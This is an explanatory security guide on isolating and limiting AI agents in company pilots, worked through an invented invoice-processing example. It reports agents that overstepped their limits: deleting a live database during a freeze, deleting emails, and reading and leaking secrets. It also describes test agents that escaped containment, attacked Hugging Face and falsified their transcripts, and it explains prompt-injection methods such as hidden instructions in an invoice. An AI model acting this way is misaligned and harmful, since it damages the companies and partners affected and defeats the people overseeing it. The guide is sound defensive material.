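# Securing internal company trials of autonomous AI agents

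## What an internal agent trial is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Asked a question, an agent may search a mailbox, open some files and send a message before it answers, whereas a chatbot just writes an answer. Companies considering an agent usually run an internal trial, or pilot, first. They try the agent for a limited time on their own staff, systems and data to help them decide whether to adopt it.

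A trial runs on real material, so its mistakes have real consequences. If the agent sends money to the wrong account during a pilot, that money has left the company. Some of the material also belongs to the company's partners, meaning any outside organisation (a customer, a supplier, a contractor) whose data or systems the agent can reach. Mailboxes and shared folders hold partners' prices, contracts and letters, and a partner may not know that a trial is going on.

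### What an agent consists of

The model in an agent is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a given text. By itself it can only write, so it acts through a harness, the software that connects it to its instructions, its tools and the environment where its programs run. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes back a request, known as a tool call, for instance to open a certain file. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this repeats until it writes that the task is finished.

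An agent also has memory, which includes the text of the current task so far (its context) and any notes the harness keeps between tasks. It also has credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove the right to use a system. A tool for reading contracts needs a credential for the contracts folder, but if that credential covers the whole company drive, the agent can read other files there too.

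An agent's isolation comes from its execution environment and the controls around it. Every action passes through the harness, which may add restrictions of its own, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs from the maker of ChatGPT, warns against treating the harness as a safety barrier.

### One invoice from start to finish

In this invented example, a manufacturer receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month, about 100 each working day, and tries an agent on them. The agent makes about 20 tool calls per invoice, or about 2,000 a day. It can read a shared mailbox, the purchase orders and a folder of confidential supplier contracts. At first it only drafts payments, and an accounts clerk releases them. In the last stage of the trial, it pays amounts up to €500 on its own.

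A packaging supplier emails a €460 invoice for 400 cartons. The agent opens the email and the attached PDF, finds the purchase order and compares it with the invoice. The price on the order is €1.10 per carton, or €440 in total. The agent then opens the supplier's contract and finds a clause that allows a rise to €1.15 from July. It drafts a payment of €460, adds a note citing the clause, and moves on to the next email. The clerk reads the note and releases the payment.

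Nobody told the agent to open the contract, and it might not have opened it if the two prices had matched. If the contract had been missing, the agent might have searched the mailbox for old correspondence, or written to the supplier if it had a tool for that.

### Why a passed test and a valid credential prove less than usual

Testers can check an ordinary payment program by comparing its outputs with the expected ones. The program follows steps its developers set, so steps that worked once will work again, but an agent chooses its steps on each run. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other cyber agencies, says that even identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model and changes in its environment.

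In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, recreated the situation offline and ran current models in it. The models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions, so someone who tested such an agent only once would have had a roughly even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

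An agent can also take actions nobody authorised. OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent might handle the same invoices when a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks a superior. The software stops because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that invoice processing depends on the subscription and pay for it. The payment may pass every technical check, because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, even though nobody at the company agreed to sign a contract.

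Security specialists distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may do this particular thing. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request. They therefore recommend making the authorisation decision at each tool call, instead of the usual practice of granting broad trust at the start. That practice did little damage with ordinary software because the developers had fixed what the program would do with its access, but an agent's credential does not determine what the agent will do.

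### Three causes of harm

A trial can go wrong because an attacker steers the agent, because the agent misreads its task or goes beyond it without any attacker involved, or because the company sets the agent up wrongly. Many real cases combine these causes, but each calls for different precautions.

#### An attacker steers the agent

An outsider can reach the invoice agent with just its email address. Suppose a fraudster sends a plausible invoice with a line in tiny white print that tells the reader to replace the supplier's bank details with new ones. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 essay from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. A language model continues a single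 stream of text with no inherent boundary between the company's instructions and the fraudster's, whereas a database can keep commands and data separate.

While the agent only drafts payments, the result is a draft with the wrong account number, which the clerk may catch. In the last stage, a payment under €500 goes out without the clerk checking it. A later section covers how a company can limit such text. Attackers can also get in through the agent's tools, such as a PDF reader that someone has tampered with.

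#### The agent misreads or overreaches its task

The invoice agent might read "1.250" on a German invoice as one and a quarter instead of 1,250, match an invoice to the wrong order, or pay a bill twice because the supplier sent a reminder. A tired clerk might make the same mistakes, but the agent processes 100 invoices a day. The subscription renewal is an example of overreach, because it was a sensible step towards the goal but nobody had authorised it.

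Wang and colleagues' collection includes a case relevant to the drafting stage. A user had told an OpenClaw assistant working through an inbox only to suggest deletions. As the task grew long, the assistant condensed its context to make room, lost the instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. The invoice agent could lose the instruction "only draft payments" in the same way, but it still could not release a payment if its credential did not permit it.

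#### The company sets the agent up wrongly

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* (2026) relays a case from NordLayer, a security firm. A company's project instructions pointed a coding assistant to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and a login for the personnel system. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. NordLayer has an interest in alarming stories, but the mechanism is ordinary enough to be believable. The equivalent in the invoice trial would be a hurried administrator lending the agent a finance manager's account.

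The Replit deletion shows how a faulty set-up and an agent's choice can combine to destroy data. In the rebuilt version, the automatic tests shared a database with the live site, and the test routine recreated one of its tables. An agent that ran the tests to check its own repair, as any careful programmer would, wiped 1,206 live records. Wang and colleagues also built a control that differed only in giving the tests a temporary database. All 15 control sessions kept their records, so a change to the set-up would have made running the tests harmless.

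### How often each cause turns up

Public records give a rough idea of how often an attacker is involved when agents cause harm. Wang and colleagues studied 199 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026 in which an agent's own action caused harm or served an attacker. In 72 of them the harm was real, and of those, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injection. Anyone who learns about agents mainly from security research could easily focus on prompt injection and neglect the harm agents cause without an attacker.

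These counts are uncertain because AI models assigned the causes from summaries of public reports. One of the human researchers checked 30 cases and agreed with the assigned cause in all of them, but when another model relabelled the 72 real cases without seeing the original labels, it agreed on the root cause in only 55 and on whether there was an attacker in 66. Where a report named several causes, the team recorded the one closest to the agent's decision, which tends to hide the company's role.

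Attacks feature more prominently in a second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry*. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) list 110 attacks or attempts seen in the wild, 92 of which did real harm, and 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of which did real harm. Their scope is broader, including robots and cases where the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. They warn that no such catalogue can yield a failure rate, since nobody counts the agents that ran without incident.

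Despite the 62 out of 72, a trial has to allow for attackers as well as for harm that occurs without them, especially if the agent handles invoices. Of the 17 incidents with enterprise agents that Wang and colleagues collected, 15 were prompt injection, though that figure mixes demonstrations with real harm. When they rebuilt incidents and tested them on five models, the share of runs that ended in harm was 20% to 31% without an attacker, 0% to 28% with injected text, and 49% to 73% where the attacker had supplied a malicious tool or package.

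### The confused deputy

One pattern, the confused deputy, appears in all three causes. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output. If such a program can write to files that its users can't, a user can write to one of those files through the program by naming it. The program is the deputy, and it is called confused because it doesn't keep track of whose authority it is using.

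*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition exactly. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user although

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R.

In that example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent that does for everyone's salary. In the invoice trial, a warehouse trainee who cannot open the contracts folder could ask the agent what the company pays a rival carton supplier, and the agent would look it up and tell him. He might mean no harm. The login and the agent's access are both genuine, and the log shows a routine read by a trusted system.

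Agents are prone to this because developers generally do not train models to question whether the person giving an instruction has the authority to give it (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". He treats prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem in which the fraudster who sent the PDF plays the trainee's role. He argues that the classical problem can be fixed, but that a company can only reduce the likelihood and damage of prompt injection. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

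### Blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI offers three terms for describing how bad failures can become if they get through. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, do or contact. The effective blast radius, or blast radius for short, is the harm still possible after accounting for all enforced safeguards. The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

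At the drafting stage, if the payment system refuses any release under the agent's credential, the maximum completed effect cannot be a payment, because the clerk decides whether to release it. It is probably a disclosure. The agent can read every supplier contract, and if it can also send email, one message to the wrong address permanently discloses a partner's prices. The clerk's approval does not prevent this. OpenAI likewise notes that when an agent drafts replies to customers, approval before sending does not undo the reading or close other routes by which data could leave. The blast radius is larger than the maximum completed effect because it also includes the bad drafts that a busy clerk approves too readily.

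In the last stage, the answer is €500 only if some independent decision follows each payment. If the limit applies per payment and nothing caps the total, the agent could make 100 payments of €500 in a working day, or €50,000, and could pay a €5,000 bill in ten parts. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such accumulation among the main unsolved gaps in how companies authorise agents. A crude remedy for this trial is to have the payment system stop the agent at, say, €2,000 a day until a person has checked, though this leaves the contracts as exposed as before.

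### What the six cyber agencies advise

The most authoritative general advice so far dates from May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical scenario. The right-hand column below applies the categories to the invoice trial.

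| Risk category | The agencies' scenario | In the invoice trial |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool inherits all of it. | A tampered PDF reader opens the way to the contracts folder. |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission checks from start-up. A compromised scheduling component lets an attacker reach account functions. | The agent keeps access to a system long after the task that needed it. |
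| Behaviour | A patching agent also deletes firewall logs, because a user outside the privileged IT group asked it to. | The agent marks disputed invoices as settled, because its goal is an empty queue. |
| Structural | Agents hand muddled tasks to one another until systems strain and false results spread. | A wrong supplier match flows on into stock and budget programs. |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which step caused the error. | A duplicate payment surfaces months later with no record of the reason. |

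The main recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

Read literally, this advice rules out the invoice trial, which involves confidential contracts from the first day and money in the last stage. Yet the same agencies also describe human approval for high-impact actions and a gradual widening of access, which would have little point if agents never did anything risky. A later section discusses the dispute over how narrow a trial should be. The agencies also advise considering whether the task needs an agent at all. Ordinary software can match an invoice to its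 purchase order when the two agree to the cent. The manufacturer could use a fixed rule for those invoices and try the agent on the rest, where judgement is useful.

### Who is responsible for what

The split of responsibilities between the company and the model provider depends on who runs the agent. When the company hosts it, OpenAI makes the company responsible for the agent's environment, credentials and access controls. The provider still runs the model and processes whatever the company sends to it, so the text of a supplier contract, for example, can leave the company's systems.

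When the provider operates the platform and the harness, it takes on much of the security work. It must secure the service and infrastructure, keep customers isolated from one another, and protect any credentials the platform stores. The company still decides who may start the agent, which data and applications it can reach, how much authority it has, and when a person must approve its actions. The company must also check that the access it granted matches what it intended. Mixed arrangements are also possible. For example, if a remote agent reaches the manufacturer's payment system through a connector on the manufacturer's own network, the manufacturer remains responsible for the connector.

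OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deployed the agent responsible for the overall outcome. That position suits a company that sells models, and a customer would do well to compare it with the contract. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors, who have no product to sell, also tell organisations to settle legal accountability and ownership of the risk in their own policies. Neither position determines legal liability. But the packaging supplier has a contract with the manufacturer and usually none with the model provider, so if its prices leak, it will contact the manufacturer first.

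## Isolating the place where the agent runs

When a company hosts an agent itself, its responsibility starts with the machine the agent runs on. The usual precaution is a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake or a planted instruction, but it doesn't help the agent read an invoice correctly. If the manufacturer's invoice agent ran on a finance manager's laptop, a tampered PDF reader could get at everything the manager can open. On a machine that holds only the agent and the day's invoices, the same PDF reader could get at much less.

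### Why a harness does not isolate anything

The harness, which carries out every tool call, is an ordinary program running under an account on a computer. When it opens a file, the operating system checks whether that account may open it, regardless of the agent's task. The harness can itself refuse certain requests, such as a request to delete a file. But many agents have a tool that runs code, and while the harness can check the request to start a script, the running script then opens files and network connections directly.

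*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) that an IBM Research team carried out on two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, and proposes repairs. Its developers let it run only commands on an approved list. The filter compared the text of each command with the list, but some approved commands could start other programs, so the testers were able to run whatever they liked on the hosting machine. From there they could reach copies of other projects' code.

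The developers had also relied on user consent and a cloud environment as safeguards. They told the testers that a user who assigns a bug to the assistant consents to everything it then does, but an attacker could hide instructions in the bug report where the user would not see them. The cloud environment had previously hosted ordinary applications, and its monitoring raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

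A barrier has to sit where the agent cannot change it, for example in the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, or the network.

### Microsoft's guidance on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram. It can run commands, control a browser and download add-ons containing code, called "skills", from a public registry. In February 2026, when companies were already piloting OpenClaw, Microsoft published guidance describing it as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer.

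The reason for isolating OpenClaw is that it takes in code and text from strangers and acts on both with valid credentials. In Microsoft's example, an attacker publishes a malicious skill, which a developer or the agent itself installs. The skill gives the attacker access to stored tokens and the agent's standing instructions. The attacker then works through normal APIs, where the activity often resembles legitimate automation, and keeps control by leaving behind a scheduled task or a permanently approved tool.

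Microsoft says the right decision for most environments may be not to deploy OpenClaw. It advises anyone who goes ahead to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate device that nobody uses for daily work, with accounts and non-sensitive data created for the agent alone. It also advises them to review the agent's saved instructions, back up its state, and rebuild the machine regularly. Microsoft sells many of the monitoring products it also recommends, but a company can take these basic precautions without buying any of them.

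The guidance carried no update notice as of 7 September 2026. The software may have changed, so a company should check the version it plans to install. In the February 2026 code that Eykholt and colleagues examined, OpenClaw already offered sandboxes, but its main session ran outside them by default, usually with all the user's privileges. A planted instruction could in principle make the agent alter its own code and switch off its protections. The permission rules were also spread over so many levels that users could easily get them wrong.

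If the manufacturer used OpenClaw, Microsoft's limit on data would keep the agent out of the real contracts folder. The manufacturer could still test the agent on invented invoices and contracts.

### Four places to run an agent

A virtual machine is software that imitates a complete computer, with its own operating system. A container also separates a program and its files from others, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine underneath. A flaw in that kernel can therefore expose the whole machine. Virtual machines generally isolate programs better, while containers start faster and are easier to delete after each task.

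| Place | What separates the agent from everything else | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff laptop | Little beyond the limits on the user's account | Saved logins, personal files and the office network |
| Dedicated virtual machine | Its own operating system and disk | Any network it can reach; changes also persist until a rebuild |
| Short-lived container | Its own files and processes, for one task or batch | The shared kernel, plus any storage or secrets that outlast the container |
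| Provider-hosted environment | The provider's sandbox, away from the company's machines | Everything the company connects to it, and faults only the provider can see |

A customer who uses a provider-hosted environment has to trust the provider for much of its security, and that trust can be misplaced. The second product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was a hosted platform on which customers built their own agents. Its containers had no limits on outgoing connections and held leftover certificates and the addresses of internal services. Data also survived from one container to the next, so one customer might have been able to read another's data. Tests of two products in 2025 cannot show how common such faults are, but they do show that the words "container" and "hosted" on a data sheet are weak evidence that a product is secure.

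A dedicated virtual machine is a sensible default for the invoice trial. The manufacturer could also start a fresh container inside it for each batch of invoices, which would limit what carries over from one batch to the next.

### Building the environment layer by layer

Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, fine-grained access control, checks on what enters and leaves the agent, and logging for every agent. Most of the layers below are part of sandboxing, and each is there in case an earlier one fails.

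#### No saved staff logins

On a computer in daily use, the browser remembers passwords, the mail program stays signed in, and programmers keep access keys in configuration files. The administrator should therefore start from a fresh system and never sign in to it with a staff account, even briefly to install something. A misled agent then cannot pose as the finance manager, for example, although it can still misuse its own credential, whose limits the next section covers.

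Companies often build new machines from a stored copy, or image, which can also contain secrets. Eykholt and colleagues advise keeping this image minimal and removing any tools and sensitive files the agent doesn't need.

#### Only the files the task needs

The administrator can make the contracts read-only, provide one folder for drafts, and leave the rest of the company drive unconnected. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running the agent under an account without special privileges and enforcing the limits with mandatory access control. Under this system, the operating system applies rules that the programs subject to them cannot loosen. The limits should then hold even if the agent runs hostile code.

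Read-only access prevents the agent from changing or deleting a contract. But the agent can still copy the contract's text into a message, so the manufacturer might supply only the contracts of suppliers with an invoice in the current batch.

#### Egress only to listed destinations

Egress is traffic or data leaving the agent's environment. Microsoft and Eykholt et al. both advise that the administrator block all egress except to named destinations. The invoice agent would need to reach the model provider's interface, the mail server, and the systems that hold orders, contracts and payments. The rule belongs in a firewall or gateway outside the virtual machine, since an agent that gained control of the machine could change a rule stored on it.

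With this list in place, a PDF reader that has been tampered with cannot send contracts straight to a stranger's server. The permitted destinations can still pass data on, though. A mail server delivers to any address unless someone restricts it, for instance to addresses inside the accounts department. The riskiest entry is any service that fetches material from the internet on request, because it may give the agent an indirect connection to it.

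#### Approved tools in fixed versions

Microsoft advises treating installing a skill like running a stranger's code, and requiring a person to approve it. It also recommends limiting which publishers' skills can be installed, locking each skill to its approved version and reviewing every update. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend keeping a register of third-party components and a list of approved tools and their versions.

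The agencies warn that attackers publish tools under names similar to those of legitimate tools, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The agencies therefore want descriptions in a standard, neutral form. The manufacturer could approve one version of one PDF reader, keep its own copy, and deny the agent permission to install anything else.

Fixing the version prevents an approved tool from changing unexpectedly. It also keeps any flaw the tool already has, so somebody must watch for security fixes and approve them promptly. Vetting will not find every flaw, even in reputable software.

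#### Logs the agent cannot write to

The cyber agencies advise placing agents in isolated areas with no write access to logs. In the invoice trial, the network gateway, mail server and payment system could each record what the agent does and send the entries to a separate machine. A misled agent could not then erase the record of a payment, and investigators would not have to rely on the agent's own account. Logs alone do not prevent harm, and their value depends on what they record and who reads them, which a later section covers.

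#### A clean rebuild after use

An agent may keep notes between tasks, so an instruction planted in an email can remain in those notes after the agent has dealt with the email. Microsoft treats rebuilding the machine as a routine control and advises doing it immediately after any suspicious behaviour. Rebuilding removes altered settings, scheduled tasks and hidden programs.

Restoring a backup can reintroduce the original problem, so someone should read the saved notes first. With OpenClaw, a backup of the workspace folder leaves out the credentials, while a backup of the whole directory includes them. Restoring those credentials is unwise if an attacker may already have them. A rebuild also does not undo changes the agent made elsewhere, such as a forwarding rule in the shared mailbox.

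### Isolation failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some of the best-documented isolation failures come from AI developers' own capability tests. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could break into computers, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Each run had its own container, meant to isolate the agent from the host machine and other agents. A network boundary was meant to keep the agent off the internet. Some tasks needed extra software, so the containers could download it from an internal package service instead of public sites.

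Agents used the package service to get around these boundaries. The service had its own internet access for fetching software, and it did not separate the activity of the many agents that shared it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the service, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

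OpenAI lacked an independent barrier behind the package service. In its technical report, it concedes that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that lead outside. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for risky model code and is adding separate layers of network control around the sandbox and around the wider cluster of machines. It is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

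OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. The package service failed on 4 July, and the next day responders found evidence that an intruder had administrator rights. They rebuilt the service and fixed the weakness they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

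Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual credential use on 19 July, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

The incident also supports keeping logs where agents cannot access them. METR found that agents had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. Its investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The figures are therefore less certain than the overall account. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

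#### Anthropic and its contractor

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, a contractor, supplied the test environment. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet connection and told the models so in its instructions, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

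The models had been told to break into fictional targets, and they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One continued even after identifying its target as real. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

No model had to break through a barrier here. The missing safeguards were a check of internet access before the tests and monitoring during them. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

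The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything. US Rep. Casar's office argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair for the period, since Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests had ended.

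### What carries over to an office trial

These incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would attack the systems around it. Nobody tells an invoice agent to break into anything, and commercial models normally come with safeguards that had been removed for the tests. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its own three incidents, though outsiders have yet to confirm this. Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm alert, concludes that two disclosures do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

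The mistakes in the set-ups apply more directly to company trials. Any company could wrongly assume that a contractor has closed a connection, or overlook a shared service that reaches the internet. In the invoice trial, that service might be a document converter, used by several departments, that fetches images from the web. An ordinary invoice task wouldn't direct the agent to exploit that connection, but a fraudster's hidden instruction could.

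An agent may also search where it shouldn't when it can't complete a task. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An agent that matches invoices can face the same problem when an invoice has no purchase order. It needs an accepted way to give up, such as passing the invoice to the clerk.

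Isolation has limits even when a company does it well. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Buyers cannot rely on the developer's testing alone either. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. For an invoice agent, the practical response is to keep the material that would do the most damage if leaked, such as contracts, out of the sandbox so that it cannot leak from there.

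### Checks before switching the agent on

A tester can check the isolation by using the agent's account, with the agent switched off, to try the things the environment should prevent. This is necessary because a network diagram shows only the intended design, which may differ from what was built. The right-hand column below lists a known case that shows why each check is worthwhile.

| What the tester tries | What should happen | Why it is worth checking |
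|---|---|---|
| Contact an outside address that is not on the list | The connection fails and the gateway records the attempt | Anthropic's contractor had left internet access open |
| List every internal service that answers, and find out what each can contact | Only expected services answer, and none offers a route outside | OpenAI's package service had its own internet access |
| Search the machine for passwords, keys and certificates | The search finds nothing beyond the agent's own credential | Eykholt and colleagues found leftover certificates on a hosted platform |
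| Open a file that belongs to another task or department | The operating system refuses | The GitHub assistant could reach other projects' code |
| Install an add-on that nobody has approved | The installation fails | Microsoft's poisoned skill starts with an installation |
| Change or delete a log entry | The log system refuses | METR found falsified transcripts |
| Leave a marked file, then rebuild the environment | The file is gone | Data outlasted containers on the hosted platform |

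The tester should also confirm that the permitted connections work. If any are blocked, someone may give the agent access to the whole network so that it can process invoices.

The checks need to be repeated even after they pass. OpenAI's technical report notes that gaps often appear through human error or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. The manufacturer could run the checks as a script each morning, and again after every rebuild or change to the tools, before the agent starts work.

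If a contractor hosts the agent, the manufacturer should ask for a written list of every open connection, then run the same checks inside the contractor's environment or watch the contractor run them. Anthropic's current rules for outside testers of its less restricted models are a useful starting point. By default, a tester's environment may connect only to the model's interface, and the keys to that interface must stay outside the environment. Testers must verify this before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens, so that the monitor can end a run that leaves its agreed scope.

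Anthropic also asks these testers to have the model itself look for ways out of the sandbox, without internet access and under close human supervision. That is probably excessive for an invoice trial, where a human security tester can do this instead. The manufacturer can easily adopt another of Anthropic's rules, which is to tell the agent "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence becomes false if someone misconfigures the network. If a contractor will not allow any checks, the manufacturer should assume that the environment is open and give the agent only invented invoices.

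## Giving the agent its own identity and only the access it needs

Even on an isolated machine, the agent needs credentials to open a mailbox, purchase orders and contracts. It is safer to give the agent its own account and apply least privilege, which means granting only the access its current task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. Lending the agent an employee's login is quickest, but that login usually opens far more than the agent needs.

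### Why the agent should not borrow a login

Suppose the invoice agent signs in as the finance manager. Her account also gives it access to payroll and the bank portal, which she needs at some point in the year. The payment system records that she released a payment, whether she or the agent did it. If the agent starts paying the wrong people, the administrator can stop it only by locking her out as well.

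A key shared by several programs causes similar trouble. Nobody can tell from the log which program used it, and replacing it interrupts all of them. OpenAI advises against both shared and long-lived credentials. People should sign in through the company's normal sign-on, and the agent should use its own software identity, even when it works for a particular person. OpenAI also recommends recording the agent's components, which running copy is acting, and which task and session it is working on. If several copies divide 100 invoices a day between them, an investigator needs those details to find the copy that made a mistake.

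A separate account helps less if its access is too broad. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an assistant that serves all of a company's developers under one company-wide credential. A developer who cannot open a repository can ask the assistant to fetch the code. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it also helps intruders, since anyone who takes over a junior employee's account gains the assistant's access.

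*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates how much an agent's access can exceed what its task needs. A developer can connect a coding assistant to GitHub with a "classic" access token, which covers every repository the developer can reach. With the usual setting, the assistant then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two of the 40, both read-only. Security researchers have shown that an instruction hidden in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them.

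A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented that attack. But the developer's next task may be to fix a failing program, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. People therefore tend to grant broad access once and leave it in place.

### Four cases of too much access

TechRadar relays two cases from NordLayer, which sells security products. In the case described earlier, a coding assistant read production passwords from the same file as the token it needed. Later, in a fresh copy of the project without that file, the assistant read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the system and where developers often keep keys. This exposed more passwords. The assistant acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials. If the company had kept its other passwords in a separate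 vault, the assistant would have found only the token.

Credentials are often stored where an agent can read them. SC Media reports one count that found hardcoded secrets in about a third of internal code repositories. People pasting keys and passwords into tools such as Slack and Jira accounted for 28% of internal exposures. The invoice agent's shared mailbox could easily contain credentials too.

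Goel tested how readily an agent accesses such secrets. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools, including one for running commands. Without protections, it accessed secrets in environment variables in all 10 runs of one scenario. In another, it used the command tool in 4 of 10 runs although simple file tools were enough. Simple countermeasures, such as clearing the environment variables, substantially reduced unsafe behaviour across the tests. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these problems, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they occur in ordinary office work.

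In NordLayer's other case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation site, but the assistant's official connection blocked the request. The employee asked whether a newly created API token would offer another way in, and it did. The company had restricted one connection but left another open, and a check on the site itself would have covered both. NordLayer's monitoring product detected the leak, and TechRadar names no company in either case, so outsiders cannot easily check the accounts.

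At the end of 2025, Amazon's coding assistant Kiro triggered disruptions at AWS, the company's cloud business, after a misconfiguration let it bypass the normal approval requirements. This account comes from *What zero-trust looks like for AI agents*, an SC Media column by Art Poghosyan, chief executive of the security vendor Britive. He gives the incident one paragraph and does not quote Amazon or explain which setting was wrong. He thinks Kiro worked as designed and AWS lacked the necessary guardrails. If so, AWS needed to correct Kiro's access, and better instructions to the model would not have been enough.

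The Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Poghosyan points out that "code freeze" works on people because they recognise it as a binding rule, and warns companies not to assume that an agent will do the same. A company can enforce a freeze by making every credential for the live database read-only until the freeze ends, so that the database rejects a deletion however the agent interprets its instructions. The tests that wiped the records in the rebuilt version should also have had a credential that worked only on a test copy. Poghosyan also recommends keeping development, staging and production separate, with a person's explicit approval required to cross between them.

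### How one request gets its access

OpenAI describes a chain of checks that avoids standing access. In the invoice trial, it might work as follows for the €460 carton invoice.

The accounts clerk signs in with her own account and starts the morning's batch of invoices. For each invoice, the company's software creates a task with a task token, a piece of data that other programs can verify. The token names the clerk, the running copy of the agent and the purpose, which is to match one invoice and draft its payment. It also has an expiry time, but it does not give access to any files.

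When the agent needs to read the supplier's contract, its harness presents the token to a credential service. The service checks that the purpose covers the request, then issues a credential that can read only that contract for 15 minutes. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in the PDF to fetch every contract in the folder, the service refuses access to the others.

This works only if the service can identify the supplier a task concerns without relying on the agent. The company's software could look up the sender's address in the supplier records before the agent opens the email. A fraudster who forged the address could still make the agent open the wrong contract, but only one contract per invoice.

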